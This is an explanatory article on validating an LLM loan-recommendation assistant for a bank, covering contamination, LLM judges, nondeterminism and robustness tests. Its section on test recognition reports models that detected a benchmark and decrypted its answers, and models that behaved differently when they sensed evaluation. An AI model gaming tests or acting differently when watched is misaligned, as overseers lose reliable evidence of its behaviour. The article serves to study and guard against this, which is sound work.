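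A model with web access can find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

Private test cases avoid most of this, provided they stay private. The validator should check that the vendor's terms rule out training on the bank's prompts. The assistant's developers should not see the final test set either, because they could adjust the prompt to pass every case without improving the assistant's answers to new ones. The old rule of testing on data that the builders did not use still applies, with changes. The bank can withhold its cases from its own developers, but it has to rely on new cases and a contract to avoid overlap with the vendor's training data.

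### Models that recognise a test

Fresh, private test cases can still mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of about 750, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models reached 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The paper treats these results as an upper limit on what models notice without a prompt, assuming the models answered honestly.

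What recognition does to the results is much less clear, and the evidence points in several directions:

- **Better behaviour in the test.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempts models to cheat. One added line saying that this was a benchmark cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, the same line made little difference (57% to 53%). This was a quick experiment in one setting, and its author calls it very tentative.
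- **Worse behaviour in the test.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation changed nothing significant, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the evaluation moved its score substantially up or down.
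- **Little effect.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's written remarks about being tested. In open-weight reasoning models, this had small effects at most on the answers.

Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that what a model infers about the examiner's aims matters more than whether it detects that it is being tested. That would also explain some of the disagreement, since a model can infer those aims correctly in one test and incorrectly in another.

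Some advanced models already seem to recognise when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust the results.

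The loan assistant is probably less exposed to this problem, because an ordinary loan application gives little hint of what a tester might want. The risk is greater when a test's purpose is obvious, as with two identical applications in a row under different names. The validator can send test cases through the normal software in the normal format, mix them with others, and avoid labels such as "Test applicant 14". Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by the model's internal activity. A bank that rents its LLM cannot do this, but it can have experts review a random sample of live cases and compare the error rate with the test's. If the assistant errs in 2% of test cases and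 6% of similar live ones, the validator should not rely on the 2%, whatever the cause of the gap.

### Recommendations and other bounded answers

The loan assistant's recommendation is a bounded answer because it must be one of three words. A figure the assistant copies from a payslip is also bounded. The validator can compare both kinds of answer directly with the key, and accuracy still works as a metric without changes.

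Suppose the validator runs 500 applications:

| Right answer | Assistant: approve | Assistant: refer | Assistant: decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (250) | 235 | 10 | 5 |
| Refer (100) | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Decline (150) | 6 | 12 | 132 |

The assistant is right in 447 cases, or 89.4%, but this figure doesn't show how often it makes the errors on the scope sheet. It approves 6 of the 150 applicants it should decline (4%) and declines 5 of the 250 it should approve (2%). A different assistant could also score 89.4% by sending 53 clear cases to an officer, which would take some time but harm nobody.

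AUC and calibration can be used only if the system produces a number. For a credit score, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The loan assistant gives no score. Some vendors supply the probability of each token, but a 90% probability of "approve" is the chance that the model will write that word, not the chance that the applicant will repay.

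The token probability may still be useful as a sign of confidence. If the bank wants to send every recommendation with a probability below 80% to a senior officer, the validator can check the probabilities against the answer key. About 80% of the recommendations with a probability near 80% should be right. If only 60% are, the cut-off is in the wrong place. If the vendor does not supply token probabilities, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer can serve as a rough substitute.

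The validator can still use later outcomes, with some changes, by comparing defaults among the loans that the assistant recommended approving with defaults among those that the old credit score would have approved. The missing outcomes of declined applicants are as much of a problem as before. Timing is a bigger problem, because a borrower may take a year or more to default and the vendor may have retired the LLM before the back-test is finished. The answer key is therefore more important for an LLM than for a credit score, because it gives a result before launch.

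Repayment also does not show that the recommendation followed the policy. An applicant with a 55% debt-to-income ratio may well repay, even though "approve" was the wrong recommendation.

### Written reasons and retrieved sources

The written reason has no single right wording, so it can't be scored by comparing it with a reference answer. Older measures of text quality count the words that two texts share. "Debt payments are 38% of income, below the 40% limit" and "Debt payments are 38% of income, above the 40% limit" differ by only one word, but the second is false. A good reason in different words could score much lower than the false one.

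The validator can instead split the reason into separate claims and check each one. Ordinary software can do some of this, for example by comparing every figure in the reason with the application and the debt-to-income calculator's output. This is cheaper and more reliable than using another LLM.

The assistant also relies on retrieved documents, so the validator needs to know whether the search or the LLM caused an error. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use three scores for this:

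- **Context relevance:** whether the search returned all the information that the question needs, and little else.
- **Faithfulness:** the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support.
- **Answer relevance:** whether the answer deals with the question completely and without padding.

For the applicant at 38%, the three can come apart:

| What happens | Context relevance | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
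|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns the old policy, and the assistant writes "38% exceeds the 35% limit" | Poor | Full | High |
| The search returns the new policy, and the assistant writes "38% is within the 40% limit, and the bank favours homeowners", which the policy does not mention | Good | One claim of two | High |
| The search returns the new policy, and the assistant writes only "The bank's limit is 40%" | Good | Full | Low |

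In the first row, an assistant with perfect faithfulness turns down a qualified applicant. Faithfulness measures agreement with the retrieved text, not with the truth, so the validator also has to compare the answer with the current policy. If experts have listed the passages each case requires, the validator can easily score the search separately by counting how many of those passages the search returned.

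Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe three automated methods for scoring hallucinations, which are claims that the model made up. The first gives the source and a piece of the answer to a model trained to judge whether one text contradicts another. The second has the LLM answer the same prompt several times and checks for disagreements, on the theory that invented details change from run to run. The third has an LLM turn the key facts of the answer into questions, answer those questions separately and compare the results.

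Each method misses some kinds of error. If the search returns the old policy every time, the assistant will write "35%" every time, and the second method will rate it perfectly consistent. The first method won't detect any contradiction with the source either. All three scores can be wrong, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues think people always need to check a sample and estimate how often the scores are wrong.

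### Validating an LLM judge

Some qualities of a written reason, such as completeness and clarity, are hard to check with simple rules. Experts can score a few hundred reasons, but not every reason after every change. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge also needs validating because its errors affect decisions.

The first requirement is a written rubric with specific questions, such as "Does the reason state the applicant's debt ratio?", "Does it name the policy rule that decided the case?" and "Does it make any claim that the file does not support?" These leave the judge much less room to reward good prose than "Is this a good reason?" does. Each question needs examples of a pass and a fail, and the rubric should cover every error on the scope sheet that a written reason can contain.

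A judge can miss most defects when its rubric leaves out a category. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a system that takes coffee orders in Singapore. Reviewers read all the transcripts by hand and compared their findings with those of the automatic check that could block a release. The check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 confirmed defects in another.

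The judge had flagged many of them. In 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. But its rubric had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The release check did not use the rubric scores, since it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A validator can find this kind of fault by planting known wrong answers and checking whether they reach the person who should act on them.

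Next, two lending experts should label the same answers independently. Raw agreement between them can look better than it is when most answers are good. Suppose both experts pass 170 of 200 reasons, both fail 10, and they disagree on 20, with each of them passing half of those. They agree 90% of the time. But each passes 90% of the reasons, so two people who handed out passes at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room they fill:

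κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.44, the experts probably read the rubric differently, and they should resolve their differences before anyone compares the judge's scores with theirs. For scores from 1 to 5, weighted kappa counts a three-point gap as worse than a one-point gap.

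LLM judges also have biases that human labels can help to expose. Payzun and colleagues list nearly twenty pitfalls with remedies, among them these:

| Bias | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The judge prefers whichever of two answers comes first | Run both orders |
| Length | A long, weak reason beats a short, accurate one | Score conciseness separately |
| Own family | The judge favours answers from its own vendor's models | Use judges from other vendors |
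| Authority | Confident references raise the score, even invented ones | Check facts separately from style |

Position bias matters when the judge compares two answers, for example from an old and a new prompt. The other biases can distort even a simple pass or fail score. A panel of different judges helps with family bias, but Payzun and colleagues warn that judges can share blind spots and agree on a wrong answer. They recommend sending cases where the judges strongly disagree to an expert instead of averaging the scores. The bank should also keep the judge's version and prompt fixed, or an update to the judge could be mistaken for a change in the loan assistant.

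### Correcting the judge's score

Even a validated judge makes mistakes, and its raw pass rate will usually be wrong as a result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests. Let *a* be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, *r* the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and *p* the share of all answers that it passes. If θ is the true share of right answers, then

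*p* = θ*a* + (1 − θ)(1 − *r*)

The first term covers right answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers wrong answers that it lets through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of the loan assistant's reasons. On answers with human labels, it accepted 99% of the right ones and rejected 60% of the wrong ones. The corrected pass rate is

(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.59 = 93.2%

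The error rate is therefore 6.8%, not 5%. Out of 1,000 reasons, about 68 are wrong. The judge catches 41 of them and misses 27. It also rejects 9 correct ones.

This looks more precise than it is. Wrong answers are scarce, so the 60% may be based on very few of them. If it comes from 12 rejections among 20 wrong answers, the judge's true rejection rate could be between about 39% and 78%, and the error rate between about 5% and 11%. The 99% and the 95% are uncertain too. If the 99% comes from 198 of 200 right answers and the 95% from 1,000 test answers, the formula that Lee and colleagues give for combining the uncertainty in all three percentages puts the error rate between about 3% and 11%.

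Collecting more wrong answers is only part of the remedy. Most of the assistant's answers are right, so a small error in the 99% matters a lot. If it were 98%, the estimated error rate would drop from 6.8% to 5.2%. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labelling effort, which in this example gives roughly three right answers for every wrong one.

A bank might not need the judge at all. Its experts labelled 220 answers to calibrate the judge. If they had instead labelled 220 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, they would have found about 15 wrong ones and put the error rate between about 4% and 11%, which is slightly more precise than the estimate using the judge. Lee and colleagues compared seven current judges with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, and found that none was accurate enough to improve on using the human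 labels alone. By their formula, when the true pass rate is 93%, a judge that is equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones has to be right about 95% of the time to be worth using. On an easier benchmark, even a small model was accurate enough to be worth using.

The judge becomes worthwhile when the bank reruns its tests after every change to the prompt or the policy, because the bank can reuse the human labels. This works only while the judge's error rates on new answers match those on the old ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on the same assumption. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. It was correct on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs. To calculate the margin of error, they resampled whole papers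 instead of single pairs, since pairs from the same paper are not independent. A lender with several test cases per applicant should likewise resample applicants.

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces the problem to the denominator, *a* + *r* − 1. If a judge accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 30% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.10, and a change of one point in the raw pass rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. An alternative starts from the pass rate in the human-labelled set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rates on that set and the test set. It works better with a weak judge, but Lee and colleagues show that its basic version is biased when the labelled set has a different share of right answers from the test set, as happens when the validator has deliberately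 collected wrong ones.

If a judge never rejects an answer, no formula can recover the true pass rate from its verdicts. Its pass rate is 100% however many answers are wrong, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their release check. The rule of three also needs adjusting when the judge is imperfect. If a judge catches 60% of wrong answers and flags none in 300 independent cases, the error rate could still be about 1.7%, rather than the 1% given by the unadjusted rule.

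## Measuring how much answers vary between identical runs

Replication is one of the simplest tests of a conventional model. The validator reruns the model with the developers' code, data and settings and expects the same numbers. If a credit model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 4.1% in the developers' files and 4.3% in the rerun, the two set-ups must differ. The validator then looks for the difference, which may be an undocumented adjustment or a newer copy of the data.

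If the loan assistant answered "approve" for the developers but "refer" for the validator, the validator can't tell from those two answers alone whether the set-ups differed or the model happened to sample a different token.

### Why the answer changes

Most of the variation comes from the random draw of tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, but its answers can still differ between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 80 different answers from an open model asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

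Rounding and server load together cause this variation. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A vendor's server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and when the batch size changes, the software adds the same numbers in a different order. This shifts the token scores very slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. The loan assistant's recommendation can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's server is.

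Answers also vary with the hardware used to run a model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The contest has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the effect; on a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

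Engineers can remove this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the rewritten calculations. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later system, LLM-42, which enforces identical results only for the requests that need them, so most traffic avoids the slowdown.

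A bank that runs an open model on its own servers can use these methods, but a bank that rents its LLM has to ask the vendor. Some vendors let customers fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls the sampling but not the numerical differences. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), those differences also shift the token probabilities, so they may matter above temperature zero too.

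Identical answers are not necessarily better, because they can hide how close a decision was. If the assistant gives "approve" a probability of 51% and "refer" 49%, it will recommend approval almost every time at temperature zero. The validator should test at the temperature the bank will use, and rerun borderline applications at a higher one to find these near-ties.

### From one answer to a distribution

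The replacement for exact replication is to treat each answer as one draw and estimate how often each outcome occurs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, set out a procedure for this. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa but wrote in their own names. For the loan assistant, the steps are:

1. **Fix the conditions.** These are the versions on the scope sheet, the exact prompt, the temperature and the application. Each run starts in a new session, so that earlier answers cannot influence it.
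2. **Run the application N times.**
3. **Map each answer to an outcome.** For the recommendation, this is "approve", "refer" or "decline".
4. **Estimate the distribution.** If outcome *i* occurs *n_i* times, its estimated probability is *p_i* = *n_i*/*N*.

The validator should first repeat identical runs with the live search and tools, because applicants will face that setup. If the recommendations vary, a second set of runs with the retrieved passages and tool results kept the same will show whether the LLM itself contributes to the variation.

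Suppose the right recommendation for one application is "refer", and 100 runs give 67 "refer", 24 "approve" and 9 "decline". The developers then tighten the prompt, and another 100 runs give 87, 11 and 2. Call the first distribution *p*, the second *q* and their midpoint *m*. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use four measures that apply here:

| Measure | Formula | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | ½ Σ \|*p_i* − *q_i*\| | 0.20 | The largest change in the probability of any outcome or group of outcomes |
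| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ D(*p*, *m*) + ½ D(*q*, *m*), where D(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a_i* log₂(*a_i*/*b_i*) | 0.045 | Detecting changes in rare outcomes |
| Probability of an undesirable outcome | Sum of *p_i* over the wrong outcomes | 33%, then 13% | Whether errors became rarer |
| Expected loss | Σ *p_i* *C_i*, where *C_i* is the cost of outcome *i* | $294, then $122 | Whether the damage became smaller |

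The last row uses assumed costs of $1,000 for a wrong approval and $600 for a wrong decline. The cost of a wrong decline should include the applicant's loss as well as the bank's.

Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence both range from 0 (identical) to 1 (no outcome in common), but the divergence is more sensitive to changes in rare outcomes. If a wrong answer goes from 45% to 50% of runs, or from 0% to 5%, the total variation distance is 0.05 either way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.002 in the first case and 0.025 in the second, so it is better for detecting a new kind of error.

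Neither distance shows whether a change is good or bad, so the validator also needs the probability of an undesirable outcome and the expected loss. These two measures can lead to different conclusions. If the new prompt had turned every wrong decline into a wrong approval, the probability would have stayed at 33%, but the expected loss would have risen from $294 to $330.

### A borrower with a 40% debt ratio

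Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried the method on a task much like the loan assistant's. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 towards debts and has missed no payments. Under the rules in the prompt, risk is low if debt payments are below 30% of income, medium between 30% and 50%, and high above 50%, with stricter classes for missed payments. The ratio is 40%, so the right answer is "medium".

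They asked for the classification in five ways. In three wordings, they asked for only the category but told the model to calculate or review the ratio. In the fourth, they asked for the ratio on one line and the category on the next, and in the fifth, they asked for the category first and an explanation below it. They ran each wording 100 times at temperatures of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The share of right answers depended strongly on the wording, although the facts and rules never changed. Every wrong answer was "high". Telling the model to review the ratio did not reliably improve the results, which sometimes got worse.

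Some answers to the category-first wording contradicted themselves. One began with "High risk", calculated a ratio of 40%, and ended with a correction to "Medium risk". This wording produced the right category in all 300 runs if the final category counts, but not if the first one does. Software that takes the first line would record a high-risk borrower, while an officer who reads to the end would see a medium-risk one. The validator should therefore write the rule for mapping answers to categories before the runs and match it to how the real system uses the answer.

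An LLM writes from left to right, so a category at the top of an answer cannot use a calculation that appears below it. This probably explains the self-corrections, and it is a reason to have the loan assistant write its explanation before its recommendation. The experiment covers only one borrower and one small model, at temperatures a lender would probably avoid, so the error rates do not transfer to other systems.

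The second task was to name the best music album ever. This has no right answer, so the task can only show whether answers shift. With 50 runs per condition, the model named Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90%, 88% and 82% of runs at the three temperatures, and the Beatles' *Abbey Road* in the rest. When the model could answer with a list, *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* usually came first. A validator who tests a short version of the loan assistant's output, such as the recommendation without the reason, may likewise be testing behaviour that differs from the full version's.

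Garcia-Lorite and Merino then added a sentence about the user before the question. When the user's stated age rose from 60 to 70, the favourite changed to *Abbey Road* at every temperature. After "I don't like Pink Floyd", the model still named the Pink Floyd album in about a fifth of runs. "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon" worked better but still failed in 4% of runs at the two higher temperatures. In a further test with 300 runs, that sentence worked every time when it was in the same message as the question. The layout of the prompt is therefore one of the conditions to keep the same between runs.

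The 300-run test also showed that 50 runs can miss rare answers. With the instruction in a separate message, the number of different albums rose from 7 in 50 runs to 11 in 300. Fifty runs are enough to find an application's usual recommendation, but if none of them is "decline", the true decline rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three.

### Telling a shift from noise

Garcia-Lorite and Merino also reported a gender effect. These are the numbers of runs, out of 50, that named *The Dark Side of the Moon*:

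| Temperature | No gender given | "I am a male" | "I am a female" | *p*-value, female against no gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45 | 46 | 50 | 0.056 |
| 1.3 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 41 | 42 | 49 | 0.016 |

"Independent Review of Large Language Models: Testing Robustness, Bias and Regulatory Compliance" counted all three female results as shifts because each differed from the baseline by more than three runs. That tolerance is too tight, because if an unchanged model names the album 90% of the time, two sets of 50 runs would differ by more than three runs about a quarter of the time.

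The *p*-values in the last column come from Fisher's exact test and give the probability of a difference at least this large if the added sentence had no effect. At the usual 5% threshold, only the shift at temperature 2.0 is statistically significant. But all three female results moved in the same direction, and a test that combines the temperatures gives a *p*-value below 0.001, which remains significant after correcting for all 42 conditions in the study. The male results are indistinguishable from the baseline. So the female sentence very probably changed the answers, though the evidence at any single temperature is weak. Finding out whether an assistant treats applicants differently by gender would require a separate bias test on loan applications.

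Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the effect of changing a prompt with the variation between identical runs. Their method works on free text, which has no fixed outcomes to count. They draw *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to a changed one, then use an embedding model to score how similar pairs of answers are in meaning. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sets of scores, one from pairs of original answers and the other from pairs of one original and one changed answer.

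To get a *p*-value, they pool all 2*k* answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the effect size, repeating this *B* times. If *c* of these splits give an effect at least as large as the observed one, then *p* = (1 + *c*)/(1 + *B*). This needs no further calls to the model. For *m* comparisons, they suggest dividing the significance threshold by *m*, which reduces false alarms but requires more runs to detect a real effect.

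In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues put a role before a medical question. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles, such as "doctor", changed the answers significantly, but roles such as "comedian" or "child" did in five of eight comparisons. Of seven smaller models, only Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern. Gemma 2 9B's answers changed significantly with three of the medical roles and none of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that small models are less robust. Some of the significant results may be due to chance, because 72 comparisons at an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce about four false positives even if no role had any effect.

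The method suits the loan assistant's written reasons better than its recommendations, but it can miss important differences even in the reasons, because "above the 40% limit" and "below the 40% limit" may get very similar embeddings. For the recommendation, the validator can shuffle the three outcomes directly. In the example with the tightened prompt, fewer than 1% of random splits would give a distance of 0.20 or more, so the improvement is almost certainly real for that application.

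### Why reruns do not replace cases

Suppose the validator runs 200 applications five times each. That makes 1,000 answers, but they contain much less information than answers to 1,000 different applications, because an assistant that gets an application wrong once will usually get it wrong again. The within-case correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 1 if all runs of an application are right or all are wrong, and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different applications. With *N* applications and *R* runs of each,

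effective number of cases = *NR* / (1 + (*R* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.8, the effective sample size is 1,000/4.2, or about 238. The 800 extra runs therefore add about as much information as 38 extra applications would. Even unlimited reruns of the same 200 applications could not raise the effective sample size above 200/0.8, or 250.

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median correlation of 0.74, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited reruns could have narrowed the margins of error by at most 23%. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably make reruns more useful.

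Repeated verdicts from an LLM judge also add little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models each judge every answer ten times. On the main test set, the ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) notes that an error tied to a particular prompt or model recurs on every run, so averaging over more runs does not remove it.

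Treating every run as a separate case can make the results look far too precise. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, has 225 scenarios and 6,750 runs at temperature zero. Counting the runs separately would have made its standard error about 5.5 times too small. Near-duplicate cases have the same effect. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) contains about 45 questions for each maintenance rule. At 75% accuracy, counting each question separately gives a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, but the actual margin is 7.5.

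The right margin also depends on the question. A 2026 report for NIST, the US standards agency, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population that those questions represent. If the loan assistant errs in 10% of the 1,000 runs, the 95% margins are:

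| Question | Margin |
|---|---|
| How often does it err on these 200 applications? | ±0.8 points |
| How often will it err on new applications of the same kind? | ±3.8 points |
| Neither: all 1,000 runs treated as independent | ±1.9 points |

A bank deciding whether to launch the assistant needs the second row. The first row is useful for comparing two versions of the assistant on the same applications.

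Reruns are still worth paying for, partly because expert labels are expensive. If labelling an application costs $20 and a run costs five cents, the cost formula Zhou and colleagues use gives about ten runs per application. But for the same total cost, ten runs per application narrow the margin of error for new applications by only about 8% compared with single runs. They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per case to estimate the correlation, then spending the rest of the budget on new cases.

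The better reason for reruns is to find out what kind of errors the assistant makes. Suppose two assistants are each wrong 5% of the time. One always fails on the same 5% of applications, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on any application. Taking the majority answer from five runs would cut the second assistant's error rate to about 0.1% but would not help the first. Its developers need to find out what the failed applications have in common. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's work, describes a milder version of this contrast. A group of LLMs averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, but they answered each question more consistently in one set than in the other.

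### Replicating the developers' results

A validator can still replicate the developers' test by rerunning it, but must check whether any difference between the two results is larger than identical runs would normally produce. In the earlier test, the assistant was right on 447 of 500 applications. If the within-case correlation is 0.8, then 95% of the time a second run on the same 500 should be within about nine of that number. A result of 441 is no cause for concern, but 430 is a reason to look for a difference in the set-up.

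The validator should also compare the results application by application, because the totals can match even when the errors are on different applications. If 40 applications change from right to wrong and 40 others from wrong to right, the total is still 447, but the assistant is much less stable than the correlation of 0.8 implied.

Validators can still use exact replication to test the conventional parts of the system. The debt-to-income calculator should return the same ratio every time for the same inputs, and the validator should get the same accuracy figure as the developers when recalculating it from their saved answers with the same scoring rules. If either result differs, the validator has found a discrepancy that the LLM's randomness cannot explain.

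## Testing robustness by changing the input

In sensitivity analysis of a conventional model, a validator changes one input by a known amount and records how much the output changes. If the validator raises an applicant's monthly income from $4,000 to $4,400, a credit model's estimated chance of default might fall from 5.0% to 4.6%. The validator can check the direction of the change, since more income should not make default more likely, and its size, since a fall to 1% would look odd. Stress testing uses severe changes, such as cutting every applicant's income by 20%, to see whether the results still make sense.

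Both tests need a unit for measuring changes to the input, and text has none. A raise of $400 is twice a raise of $200 for every applicant. But adding two characters turns "I can repay this" into "I can't repay this", while an applicant can reword a whole letter without changing a fact. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning changed, and embeddings are not a reliable measure either. So a validator can report how often the loan assistant's recommendation changes under a particular kind of edit, but not how far it moves per unit of text.

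The validator can still vary the numbers in the text by measured amounts. For example, it can take an otherwise sound application, vary the debt payments so that they run from 36% to 44% of income, and run each version 20 times. The policy has a sharp limit at 40%. If the assistant approves 20 of 20 runs at 38%, 15 at 39%, 6 at 41% and none at 43%, its approvals fall gradually instead of stopping at the limit, and the outcome for applicants near 40% depends on chance. Sensitivity analysis therefore still works for the figures in an application, but the wording needs a different procedure.

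### Choosing the changes and stating what should happen

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe robustness testing as controlled changes to the input, each with an expected output. The validator writes down the expected effect before running anything, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. For the loan assistant, the plan might look like this:

| Kind of change | Example | Expected effect |
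|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I lost my job in May" becomes "My employment ended in May" | None |
| Typing errors | "employment" becomes "emploument" | None |
| Layout and order | The letter lists debts before income | None |
| Irrelevant detail | The applicant mentions a new puppy | None |
| Long documents | The same car loan appears on page 38 of the bank statements instead of page 2 | None |
| Other languages | The letter is in Spanish | None |
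| Retrieved documents | The search returns the same passages in another order | None |
| Retrieved documents | The search returns the old policy beside the new one | The assistant applies the new one |
| Missing data | The payslip is gone | "Refer" |
| Outside the permitted use | The applicant wants $60,000, or a mortgage | No recommendation, and a handover to the right team |
| Long conversations | The officer adds documents one at a time over six turns | Same recommendation as when they all arrive at once |

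These tests take little work because they don't require an answer key. The validator can tell that two wordings of the same application should get the same answer without knowing whether that answer should be "approve". However, the tests cannot detect an assistant that is consistently wrong.

The plan also needs changes that should move the answer, because an assistant that recommends "refer" for everyone would pass every test whose expected effect is "none". Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, made such changes in an experiment close to the loan assistant's work. Three AI systems read complaints that US consumers had made about financial firms and chose no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. In 200 complaints, Priest added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, or recast the problem as the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, awarded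 money 91.5 percentage points more often in the first version than in the second. Its answers clearly depended on the facts, so it was worth measuring how much wording alone changed them.

### Checking that the meaning survived

If rewording the input changes a fact, a changed recommendation may be correct. Automatic synonym replacement is especially risky because it can turn an "outstanding debt" into an "excellent debt". In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), an experiment on marking students' answers, synonym swaps hurt the LLM grader's performance more than typing or scanning errors did. But when the researchers looked at two answers that the grader had wrongly failed, they found that a swap could alter the meaning or break the grammar, which may partly explain the grader's mistakes.

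Checks on reworded questions are better when the writer and the checker are different. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whom models choose to protect, used one model to rewrite 285 questions and two others to compare each rewrite with its original, without seeing each other's verdict. The final comparison covered 262 questions, with four runs of each accepted rewrite. The researchers still limit their finding to the rewrites they tested.

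Models used to check whether rewrites preserve the facts can disagree badly. Priest had two models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, imitating writers of different ages, places, education and social status, with instructions to keep every fact. Two other models audited a sample. One flagged a material change in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, and their agreement on individual rewrites was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.16). In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that 99.8% of their altered test questions kept all the crucial information, but a short exam question has fewer facts to lose than a complaint.

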